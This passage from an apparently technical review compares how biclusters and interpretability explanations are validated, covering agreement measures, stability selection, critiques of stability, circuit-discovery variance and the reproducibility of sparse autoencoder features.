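Clustering error lacks homogeneity because it counts only the cells in the best pairing, however the rest are arranged. In one of Horta and Campello's examples, the wrong cells in two biclusters change from an orderly arrangement to a mixed one, but clustering error stays at 0.6. The Campello soft index, which measures how well two results agree on which pairs of cells belong together, falls from 0.47 to 0.35. It has every property except the last, since it can reach 1 for two results that differ. Horta and Campello recommend both measures.

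The choice of measure makes a large difference. Horta and Campello planted one bicluster of 30 rows and 8 columns in a matrix of random noise and ran an algorithm called pCluster, which returned three nearly identical versions of it. This result scored 0.91 on relevance and 0.94 on recovery, but only 0.30 on clustering error, where, despite the name, higher is better. They then kept only one of the three biclusters, which most people would consider an improvement. Clustering error rose to 0.89, but relevance and recovery both fell to 0.89. In another test, with ten planted biclusters, an algorithm called Bimax found only one of them but still had a relevance of 1.

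Measures for ordinary clusterings have similar problems. In *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2019) found many disagreements between these measures, which affected which algorithm ranked best in applications.

Large biclusters also overlap by chance. If two blocks each contain an independently chosen random half of the rows and half of the columns of a large matrix, each covers a quarter of the cells, they share about a sixteenth, and their Jaccard index is about 0.14. If each block contains 90% of the rows and columns instead, the index is about 0.68. Two random blocks that each cover a share s of the matrix have an index of about s/(2 − s). An average agreement of 0.5 is therefore far above chance for a bicluster that covers 1% of the matrix, but about what chance would produce for one that covers two thirds.

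Some measures give more weight to large biclusters. In a version of relevance that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2009, each bicluster counts in proportion to its number of cells. If a bicluster of 900 cells has a best match of 0.9 and one of 100 cells has no match at all, the ordinary average is 0.45 and the weighted average is 0.81. This weighting makes sense for someone interested in the whole matrix, but it can hide the loss of a small bicluster. In 2011, Lee and colleagues used stability to validate whole bicluster solutions, with an index of how well a solution reproduces when the data vary. Such an index is useful for comparing algorithms or settings, but an analyst deciding which genes to study further still needs the figure for each bicluster.

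### Deleting the biclusters that do not come back

Orme and colleagues also use stability to decide which biclusters to keep. Their algorithm first removes biclusters that resemble those from shuffled data. It then draws 90% of the rows and columns, reruns the search and finds the best match for each remaining bicluster. By default, it does this five times. Finally, it deletes any bicluster whose average match score is no higher than a threshold ω, which the researchers set to 0.4 for their artificial data.

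Five repeats are few for such a decision. Suppose the algorithm finds a bicluster perfectly in 70% of subsamples and misses it completely in the rest. Its true average is 0.7, well above the threshold, but it has a 16% chance of appearing in at most two of the five subsamples and being discarded. A bicluster that appears in only 30% of subsamples has the same 16% chance of being kept. With fifty repeats, the first bicluster would almost never be discarded, but the second would still have about a 5% chance of being kept.

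The procedure also has two limitations. If the original result contains the same bicluster twice, both copies will match the same new bicluster and survive. And because each rerun uses the number of biclusters that the algorithm chose on the full data, the test can show that a particular bicluster is unstable but not whether the algorithm would choose the same number again.

Orme and colleagues let the user choose the stability threshold, which is a compromise between losing real biclusters and keeping false ones. They tested how well it can be chosen without known labels. Their real data were news articles with known topics (3Sources and BBCSport), cells with known treatment times (A549) and patients with known types of cancer (TCGA). Each data set has several tables about the same items, so the algorithm also has a setting for how strongly the groups in different tables should agree. They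 chose this setting first and then the threshold, using either the bisilhouette (their internal index) or the F-score, which requires the known labels.

| How they chose the two settings | 3Sources | BBCSport | A549 | TCGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both by bisilhouette | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Agreement between tables by bisilhouette, threshold by labels | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Both by labels | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

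The numbers are F-scores, so higher is better. Choosing the threshold by bisilhouette instead of by labels lowered the F-score on all four data sets, by between 0.19 and 0.27. A drop is not surprising, because the thresholds in the second row were chosen to maximise the F-score, but its size is important. The threshold does not explain the whole drop, since Orme and colleagues also ran each version with five random seeds and picked the best run using the same score they used to choose the threshold.

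The second and third rows show that the bisilhouette did much better at choosing the other setting. Using it lost 0.11 on BBCSport and almost nothing on the other datasets.

Orme and colleagues blame the weakness mentioned earlier, that deleting all but the strongest bicluster raises the bisilhouette, so the score can keep rising with the threshold while real groups disappear. Suppose a data set has six real groups and the algorithm keeps a perfect copy of one. Relevance is then 1 and recovery is 1/6. The F-score, which is usually the harmonic mean of the two, would be 0.29.

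On 3Sources, the relevance of the remaining biclusters rose as the threshold increased, which Orme and colleagues take as a sign that the procedure works as desired. The rise does suggest that the less stable biclusters were the less accurate ones. But relevance does not fall when a real group goes missing, so it cannot be used to tell when the threshold has become too high.

An analyst without labels has only the first row of the table. They could report the average agreement of every bicluster instead of deleting any, so that readers can see which biclusters a different threshold would delete.

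### A limit on false selections

Stability can also be part of the search itself. Martin Sill and colleagues (2011) developed the S4VD algorithm in *Robust biclustering by sparse singular value decomposition incorporating stability selection*. It approximates the matrix by a product s·u·vᵀ, so its coherence model is multiplicative. Here s is a number, u contains a weight for each gene, and v contains a weight for each condition. Most of the weights are zero, and the genes and conditions with nonzero weights form the bicluster.

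S4VD alternates between selecting genes with the condition weights fixed and selecting conditions with the gene weights fixed. Each time it uses stability selection, a general method that Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010. To select genes, for example, it repeats the selection on many random subsets of the conditions and keeps the genes selected in at least a fraction π of the subsets.

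The attraction of this method is that it limits the expected number of false selections, V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of candidate genes, q is the average number of genes selected per subset, and π has to be above 0.5. With 10,000 genes and π = 0.8, the denominator is 6,000. To keep the bound at or below 1, the analyst has to make the selection strict enough that q is at most √6,000, or about 77 genes.

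The bound comes from splitting the conditions at random into two halves and selecting genes separately in each. If selection is no worse than guessing, the probability that a gene unrelated to the bicluster is selected in a given half is at most q/p, here 0.0077. The probability that it is selected in both is at most (q/p)², or about 0.00006.

This is repeated for many random splits. A gene selected in 80% of the halves is missing from 20% of them, so at most 40% of the splits have a half that misses it, and both halves select it in at least 60% of the splits. In general, a gene selected in a proportion π of the halves is selected by both halves in at least 2π − 1 of the splits. For an irrelevant gene, the expected share of splits in which both halves select it is at most 0.00006, so by Markov's inequality the probability that this share reaches 60% is at most 0.00006/0.6, or about 0.0001.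 With at most 10,000 irrelevant genes, the expected number that are selected in at least 80% of the halves is therefore at most about 1.

This depends on several assumptions. All irrelevant genes must be equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful if some of them vary much more than others or are correlated with genes in the bicluster. The selection must also do no worse than random guessing. The proof uses subsets of half the conditions and treats the conditions as independent, whereas neighbouring measurements in a time series usually resemble each other. The bound covers one selection step with the weights on the other side held fixed, but in S4VD those weights come from the same data.

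The bound is also of little help for large biclusters, because q includes correct selections. If a bicluster really has 200 genes and the algorithm finds them all each time, q is at least 200 and the bound is at least 6.7. The problem is worse for conditions. With 50 conditions and π = 0.8, the algorithm could select no more than five on average if the bound is to stay at 1. For a bicluster with 20 conditions, the bound would be over 13. The true number of false selections could be much lower, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

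An algorithm with a guarantee against false selections can still find nothing. Orme and colleagues tested iSSVD, a later algorithm for several tables that also uses stability selection. Despite extensive tuning, it detected hardly any biclusters in their main artificial data, and it began to find them only when they strengthened the signal. They did not isolate the cause, so the failure may be unrelated to stability selection.

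### Stable but wrong

An algorithm that always returned the entire matrix would be perfectly stable. Real algorithms can also be stable for reasons unrelated to the quality of their biclusters.

The yeast experiment by Filippone and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is an example. With 8% noise, an algorithm called MSR-FCC still had a Jaccard index of 0.98, while another, PBC, had 0.28 or 0.34, depending on its settings. But on the original data, with settings that gave biclusters of almost the same size (about 15,000 cells), MSR-FCC had a much worse mean squared residue than PBC (935 against 331).

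PBC's low agreement is also less serious than it looks. With the settings that gave a Jaccard index of 0.28, noise reduced the bicluster's average size from 23,518 cells to 6,820. The Jaccard index of two blocks can't exceed the ratio of the smaller size to the larger, which here is 0.29, so the smaller biclusters must have been almost entirely inside the original one. An analyst might still trust the genes that remained.

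Filippone and colleagues found that the stability and quality of PBC's results rose and fell together as the amount of noise changed, but they found no such relationship for MSR-FCC. Stability may therefore be more useful for comparing different runs of one algorithm than for deciding which of two algorithms is better.

In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál gave a more general argument against equating stability with truth. They studied algorithms that group data by minimising an objective function, and defined instability as the expected difference between the clusterings of two independent samples. They proved that, as the samples grow, such an algorithm becomes stable if only one clustering minimises the function, whether or not that clustering has the right number of groups. The algorithm remains unstable if several clusterings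 tie for the minimum because the data are symmetrical.

For example, suppose the data form three tight groups of equal size on a line, at 0, 2 and 10, and an analyst asks for two groups. The k-means algorithm tries to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its group. With one point from each group, this sum is 2 if the groups at 0 and 2 are merged and 32 if those at 2 and 10 are merged. If the algorithm finds the minimum, every large sample will give the same answer, so the two-group result is stable even though the data form three groups.

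If the groups are instead at 0, 5 and 10, merging the middle group with either neighbour gives an error of 12.5. The better choice depends on which outer group has fewer points in the sample, so two samples will disagree about half the time. Two is the wrong number of groups in both cases, but the clustering is unstable only when the groups are evenly spaced.

Even if the data contain only one group, shaped like a long, thin cloud, an algorithm that has to return two groups will cut it across the middle every time.

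The theorem concerns ordinary clusterings, but the same reasoning should apply to a biclustering algorithm that optimises a score. If the algorithm has to return two biclusters when there are three, and merging one particular pair clearly gives the best score, it will merge that pair on every subsample. Resampling also cannot remove a systematic error in the data. If a laboratory processed half the samples on a different day and this changed the measurements of 50 genes, those genes and samples would form a very stable bicluster.

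### Why people use stability anyway

The practical argument for stability is older than this criticism. In *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon cluster many subsamples, compare the results in pairs, and examine the whole distribution of similarities, not just the average. They use this distribution to choose the number of clusters, and the method works with any clustering algorithm.

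Trying several numbers of groups answers part of the criticism. With groups at 0, 2 and 10, asking for two or three groups gives a stable result. Asking for four forces the algorithm to split one of the three, and if they are equally large and equally spread out, the one it splits will vary from sample to sample. An analyst who chose the largest stable number would correctly choose three. But if one group were much more spread out than the others, the algorithm would always split that one, so four groups could be stable too.

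Orme and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they write that superfluous biclusters will be unstable. This is probably often true, but the example of the spread-out group shows that it need not be.

Unlike the algorithms in the theorem, real ones do not always find the best solution, as von Luxburg discusses in her 2010 review, *Clustering Stability: An Overview*. The usual k-means algorithm starts from random centres and can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. If it has too many centres, different starts can put the extra centres in different groups, so the results vary. For such an algorithm, instability can be a useful sign that the number of groups is too high, even with a great deal of data.

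Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby replied to the theorem more directly in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples* (2007). They accepted that almost any clustering becomes stable with enough data, but argued that how quickly this happens still gives information about the number of groups.

Suppose the boundary between two groups moves by about 1/√n from one sample of n points to the next. With 100 points, it moves by 0.1. If it runs through a dense region, where each unit of length contains 40% of the data, about 4% of the points change groups. If it runs through a gap with a tenth of that density, only 0.4% do. With 10,000 points, the figures are 0.4% and 0.04%. Both clusterings now look almost perfectly stable, but ten times as many points still change groups when the boundary runs through the dense region. Comparing stability scores can therefore remain useful even when they are all close to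 1.

This answers the objection about large samples, but not the objection that a stable answer can be wrong. If the data have three groups, at 0, 2 and 10, a clustering into two groups puts the boundary in the widest gap, between 2 and 10. That boundary is stable by any of these standards, even though two is the wrong number of groups.

Defenders and critics can therefore agree that instability is a good reason to distrust a bicluster, provided that the subsamples were large enough to contain it and that it did not merely shrink. Stability is weaker evidence in its favour, especially if biclusters found in randomised matrices are also stable. An analyst can estimate how stable those are by applying the whole procedure, including the reruns, to randomised matrices. An average agreement of 0.6 on the real data is unremarkable if the randomised matrices give 0.5, but fairly convincing if they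 give only 0.1.

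## Repeating an explanation with new samples, seeds and retrained models

Researchers can also rerun an explanation to see whether it stays the same. At least four things can vary between runs, and what a changed result means depends on which of them varied.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different explanation could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | The model and the method | The model treats the two inputs differently, or the method exaggerates a small difference |
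| The method's own random samples | The model and the input or task | The method used too few samples, or several answers are almost tied |
| The seed of the explained model | The model's design and training data | The two models work differently, or the method is noisy |
| The seed or training data of a sparse autoencoder | The explained model | The model's activations do not settle which features the autoencoder finds |

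The third row has no close counterpart in biclustering. Every subsample of an expression matrix comes from the same experiment, so the analyst expects to find the same groups in each. Two networks trained from different seeds are different programs, even if they had the same training data and are equally accurate. Suppose two thermometers always agreed in the training data. One network might learn to use the first, and a retrained copy the second. Correct attributions for the two networks would then be completely different, because each would identify the thermometer that its network uses.

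If the model stays fixed, there is only one network to explain, so an explanation that changes from run to run is evidence against the method that produced it. This rule is an inference from the comparison with biclustering, and it has some exceptions.

### Small changes to the input

Yeh and colleagues, who defined infidelity, also defined a score for this kind of instability. It is the largest change in the attributions φ when the input x moves by at most a distance r:

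SENS(φ, x) = max_{‖y − x‖ ≤ r} ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

In the smoke alarm example with the booster on, the loudness equals the higher of the two detector readings. If the readings are 1 and 0.99, the gradient is 1 for the first detector and 0 for the second. Swapping the readings swaps the gradients, although the alarm is just as loud. These gradient attributions change by 1.41 when the input changes by 0.014, whereas the Shapley values would change by less than 0.01 each.

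The gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change in each reading, and only a change in the higher reading has an effect. Someone who wants to know what the detectors contribute overall should use Shapley values because they measure that, not because the gradient is unstable.

A method can also be stable without explaining anything. For example, a method could give each of the alarm's three features an attribution of 1/3, whatever the input. Its sensitivity would be 0, the best possible value, and its attributions would not change with new samples, new seeds or a retrained model. They happen to equal the alarm's true Shapley values when everything is on, but the method would give the same attributions for an alarm with a disconnected booster. The whole network, offered as its own circuit, is perfectly stable for a similar reason. A stability score is therefore useful only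 alongside a faithfulness score that such an explanation would fail.

Sensitivity matters most when someone has a motive to choose the input. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary attributions while hardly changing the prediction.

### The method's own samples

Many explanation methods use random samples to save time. Exact Shapley values, for example, average over every order of the features. With 20 features there are more than 10¹⁸ orders, so programs usually sample them at random.

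The alarm's detectors can be switched on in only six orders. Switching on the first detector adds 0.5 in two orders, 1 in one order and nothing in the other three. The average is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.37. An estimate from 100 random orders is typically wrong by about 0.04, and one from 10,000 orders by about 0.004. This kind of instability is harmless if the researcher notices it, because more computing time removes it.

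Rankings are less stable. All three features of the alarm are tied at 1/3, so the top-ranked feature will vary from run to run, even with 10,000 orders. A report that gave only the top feature would look very unstable, while one that gave the values with their margins of error would show the tie.

### Circuits from new sets of prompts

A circuit usually describes what a model does across a whole task, so finding one depends on a sample of prompts. Each prompt has a corrupted version, such as "The key to the cabinet" for "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the signal along one connection with its value from the corrupted version, and records how much the output changes. The researcher then averages each connection's changes over the prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects.

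In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the circuit found depends on the prompts. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights each, on three tasks that included subject–verb agreement. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the search on each sample. The Jaccard index between pairs of circuits averaged 0.561.

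Some of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. The fast approximations researchers normally use add noise, and with one of them the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The final selection then turns small differences in scores into differences in the circuit. Suppose ten connections score high enough to be selected every time, and another twenty are so close to the cutoff that each is selected half the time. Two circuits will share about 15 of the 25 connections that appear in either, for a Jaccard index of 0.6, even though ten connections appear in every circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit may have a stable core like this. Reporting how often each connection appears would reveal it.

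The settings of the method can matter more than the prompts. In one test, a Llama model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Changing how the method combined scores and replaced signals gave two circuits, of 28 and 10 connections, that shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer one.

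Some of the other averages are harder to interpret. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a Jaccard index of 0.799, well above the bootstrap figure, but that experiment left out subject–verb agreement. On that task, the circuits from one Llama model disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. The stability of such circuits hardly matters, because they do not reproduce the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

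Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but larger circuits can pass it more easily because they overlap more by chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) therefore compares circuits with random ones of the same size. The discovered circuits varied with reasonable choices of method, but their instability was lower than that of the random circuits (0.27 versus 0.42), so they contained information about the model.

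Later experiments suggest that better procedures can remove much of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) replies directly to Méloux and colleagues. It repeats the search on four sets of 1,000 prompts and finds that a scoring method called CEAP gives more stable circuits than the usual one, at similar faithfulness. It also finds that prompts with different sentence templates activate different circuits. If so, a circuit found from a mixture of templates depends partly on their proportions, and its instability would reflect a real difference in how the model handles each template.

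*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, finds that stability also rises steadily with the number of images. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses 1,000 random deletions from the data in each run, and 40 such runs with different seeds had a mean Jaccard index of 0.973 across 100 image classes. This indicates that 1,000 deletions are enough to average out the method's own randomness, but it doesn't measure how much the circuit would change with a new set of images.

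Some ordinary circuits are stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, using three seeds and different subsets of the prompts. The resulting circuits had Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.

A summary of a circuit can stay stable while its parts change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) averages the directions of the features in a circuit into one vector for changing a model's behaviour. When new examples replaced the old ones, the circuits for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, but the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The vector may be stable enough for someone who only wants to reduce sycophancy, but the evidence for any particular connection in the circuit is much weaker.

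### Retraining the explained model

In experiments on tabular data, Gan and colleagues varied the training sample and the model together. They split each data set at random 100 times, trained a new model on each training part, and compared the resulting lists of important features. The lists were often much less stable than the models' predictions. On one DNA data set, a method based on random forests had an agreement score above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. More accurate models did not reliably have more stable explanations.

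These results do not show whether the explanation methods were noisy or the models relied on different features. Explaining each model several times could separate these two possibilities. Suppose a method estimates the importance of "keys" by replacing it with random words. Three runs on one model give 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, and three runs on a retrained model give 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. The scores vary little for each model, so most of the difference is between the models. A researcher could then test both models on new sentences to see whether the first depends more on the subject.

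The kind of stability that matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Gan and colleagues are interested in discoveries about the world, such as which genes distinguish types of cancer. A feature that matters in one model but not in an equally accurate one is then a doubtful discovery, even if both explanations are faithful. A bank that has to explain a refused loan, however, needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, regardless of what another model would have done.

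Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained language models to measure how much they differ internally. They studied 26 designs with 2 to 12 layers and trained up to 50 copies of each from different seeds. For each attention head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of each other copy that distributed its attention most similarly over a set of prompts, then averaged these similarities.

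In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and their similarity fell further in deeper models. A training method that keeps the weights small improved stability considerably.

Scores differ between layers partly because some heads are easier to match than others. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle are more distinctive. If eight heads in a layer all do nearly the same thing, any of them will have a good match in another copy of the model. Still, a low score for a distinctive head is a warning that a circuit containing it may not exist in a retrained model.

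Two models can also agree at one level of description and differ at another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, as when adding hours on a clock. The networks consistently used the same general algorithm, but the specific representations in it varied with the seed. An explanation of the algorithm and one that listed the representations could both have been correct, but only the first would have been stable across seeds.

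### Matching the features of two autoencoders

With sparse autoencoders, researchers can keep the explained model fixed and retrain only the autoencoder. The features come out in an arbitrary order, so feature 12 in one run has no particular connection with feature 12 in another. To compare the runs, one has to match features by their directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

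cos(a, b) = ⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖‖b‖)

Here is an invented example with three features in each run.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If each feature in the first run is matched to its nearest neighbour, A and B are both matched to P, and two of the three features have a match at a threshold of 0.7. If every feature needs its own partner, the pairing with the highest total similarity is A with P, B with Q and C with R. Only one of these pairs passes the 0.7 threshold, but two pass at 0.5. The same two runs could therefore share 33% or 67% of their features, depending on the matching rule and the threshold. Their average similarity after one-to-one matching is 0.62.

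In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of different autoencoders one to one, once by the directions the encoder reads and once by the directions the decoder writes. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on the same activations of a small Pythia model in the same order, shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

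Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can achieve much better consistency. They propose the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching M:

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max_M Σ_{(i,j)∈M} |⟨a_i, b_j⟩| / (‖a_i‖‖b_j‖)

For a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active, the average was about 0.80 on Pythia. The figure for each type of autoencoder comes from the setting with the highest consistency among those tried, so an ordinary training run might do worse.

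The largest of these experiments is in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), where Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only the initial weights. For each feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7.

| Study | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
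| Paulo and Belrose | Share of features that match between two runs, by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Average similarity of matched decoder directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Average share of other runs in which a feature reappears | About 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Share of features that reappear in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Share of features that reappear in at most 5% of runs | 10% |

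These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things on different autoencoders. The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching made little difference for either Paulo and Belrose or Gerasimov and colleagues. The threshold and the size of the autoencoder matter more. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across five seeds, but its autoencoder had only 15 features.

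The strictness of the matching rule makes a large difference in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 50 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on the partner of 83% of the features, but only 29% of the features also had similarities above 0.7. With 5 million tokens, the figures were 67% and 2%, although this autoencoder had as many features as the reference and reconstructed the activations almost as well.

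Even the 67% may overstate the agreement. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both autoencoders (2782 and 1507). Each autoencoder has at least 16,384 features, so this would be a remarkable coincidence unless the two had started from the same random weights. The pair numbered 2782 had a similarity below 0.2 and quite different labels, one about the word "average" and the other about mathematical formatting. Unrelated directions in Gemma 2, the model in these examples, are almost at right angles, so a slight similarity left over from shared starting weights could be enough to pair two features.

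Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They think an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of that collection probably depended on this shared seed.

### What the unstable features are

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. On this view, an unstable feature is an artefact of where training started. Alternatively, the model may have many more real features than the autoencoder can represent, so each run finds a different selection.

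The features that only one run finds give the second view some support. Paulo and Belrose describe one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. However, Heap and colleagues showed that labels can also work well for the features of random networks, so a good label is weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

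Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs. So some features must nearly always reappear, while others rarely do.

By a rough calculation, the second view would require a pool of about 290,000 features, nine times as many as the autoencoder has. This assumes that 38% of the autoencoder's features appear in every run and that each run draws the rest at random from the pool. To match both of Paulo and Belrose's figures, a feature in the pool would need a 7% chance of appearing in any given run. A pool of that size isn't absurd for a language model, but the calculation doesn't show that it exists, because artefacts that recur 7% of the time would give the same figures.

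In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a larger set of real features does exist, and that a model builds each representation from a few of these "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small autoencoder recovers the most common atomic features and a larger one recovers more. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the features of smaller ones. On two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder they trained, up to 131,072 features.

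The theory also predicts that autoencoders trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. The overlap in features was between 26% and 59%. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was at most 15%, so similarity between the texts probably does not explain the autoencoders' shared features.

These experiments are good evidence that many common features do not depend on a particular autoencoder. They provide less evidence about the rare and unstable ones. Some of the features that disappear are mixtures of others. For example, one feature in the small autoencoder responded to mathematical transformations, the *Transformers* films and electrical transformers, while the largest autoencoder had separate features for these. The mixture was an artefact of the small autoencoder's limited space, but the features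 it combined may be real.

Experiments with planted features show that both kinds of instability can occur. Song and colleagues made artificial data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with 160 features. The best matches with the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77. The autoencoders found nearly all the true features, and the spare features probably accounted for most of the disagreement. When the data had 800 true features and the autoencoders had only 80, too few to represent them all, the averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

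Gerasimov and colleagues propose something in between. Suppose one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another finds the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No feature in one run has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so at the usual threshold the runs have no features in common. But both sets span the same space, so only the individual directions depend on the run.

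They found evidence of this in GPT-2. One autoencoder's unstable features lay mostly in a region with fewer effective dimensions than the region its stable features occupied, and the unstable features of other autoencoders lay in much the same place. They also reproduced the effect with planted features, putting 80 in general positions and 20 in a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In that case, the unstable features are poor copies of real ones, because the autoencoder can locate the real features as a group but can't separate them.

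### Telling the explanations apart

More runs would help to distinguish a finite pool from an endless supply of artefacts. If the pool in the rough calculation were real and each run drew from it evenly, only about 6% of the pool features in the next run after forty would be new. If new features kept appearing at a much higher rate, the pool would have to be far larger or very uneven, or many of the features would be artefacts. A larger autoencoder offers a more direct test, because the real features found by separate small runs should appear together in it, without the artefacts of those runs.

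In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features fell with more training, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. Unfinished training therefore does not explain all of them. Rarity explains some, since Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

For comparison, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, although the labels could still score well. Checking stability therefore revealed a difference between trained and random networks that labelling could miss.

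Finally, researchers can test features by removing them. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones from the reconstruction, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed next-word prediction much more. The unstable features therefore probably contribute little to the model's general ability, but removing a real feature for Supreme Court citations would also have little effect on ordinary text. A fairer test of such a feature is to remove it while the model processes legal citations, and to check whether the predictions change more than they do after removing a random direction of the same strength.

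## Comparing the results of different algorithms

Repeating a method can reveal random errors, but not an error that the method makes every time. A different method might not make the same error, so agreement between methods can be evidence that a bicluster or an explanation is correct. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the methods are and on whether they tend to be wrong in the same cases.

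### Seventeen algorithms and the patterns they find

In *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques*, Padilha and Campello (2017) ran 17 algorithms on 4,080 artificial data sets and 62 real ones. They first tested which patterns each algorithm could find. For each of six patterns, they made 20 matrices of 500 rows and 200 columns, with a random background and one planted bicluster of 50 rows and 50 columns. An algorithm passed on a pattern if it scored at least 0.8 on either of the two external measures that Horta and Campello recommend. If it didn't reach 0.8 on any pattern, the pattern it scored highest on counted instead.

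| Planted pattern | Algorithms that recovered it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Upregulated (every entry is 5, far above the background) | 11 |
| Shifting | 4 |
| Constant (every entry is 0) | 3 |
| Scaling | 1 |
| Shifting and scaling combined | 1 |
| Plaid | 0 |

The other two algorithms, Spectral and MSSRCC, divide the whole matrix into a checkerboard, so they had a separate test. In all, 14 of the 17 algorithms recovered only one pattern.

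The algorithms often found the patterns one would expect. For example, CPB looks for correlated rows, and it found four of the patterns, including both that involve scaling. But there were exceptions. FABIA assumes a multiplicative model but recovered only the blocks of high values. Cheng and Church's algorithm minimises the residue, which is 0 for every additive pattern, yet it recovered only the constant one. One therefore can't reliably predict what an algorithm will find from its formula.

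These results show that counting how many algorithms find a bicluster can be misleading, because 14 of the 15 would miss even a perfectly clean scaling bicluster.

Padilha and Campello then made the task harder in five ways. They added noise, planted more biclusters, varied their size, and made them overlap, first by equal and then by unequal numbers of rows and columns. They tested each algorithm only on the patterns it had handled best in the first test, but none did well in all five scenarios. BiBit, Bimax and SAMBA did well in four. BiBit and Bimax had some advantage because Padilha and Campello supplied them with the number of rows and columns in the planted biclusters.

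Many of the failures had specific causes. OPSM looks for conditions that rank in the same order for every gene, and a little noise can swap two conditions. Cheng and Church's algorithm overwrites each bicluster it finds with random numbers, which damages any other bicluster that overlaps it. COALESCE merged overlapping biclusters into one. Knowing these weaknesses helps an analyst interpret disagreements between algorithms. For example, if OPSM misses a bicluster in noisy data, that is hardly evidence against the bicluster.

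The scoring method also affected the conclusions. A 2013 comparison had found that none of its twelve algorithms could separate strongly overlapping biclusters. Padilha and Campello found three that could, two of which the earlier study had also tested. They attribute such differences mainly to their better measures. They also had to relax a filter that deletes any bicluster sharing more than 25% of its cells with a larger one. In the hardest case, the two planted biclusters shared 36% of their cells, so the filter would have deleted a correct bicluster.

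### Gene annotations as outside evidence

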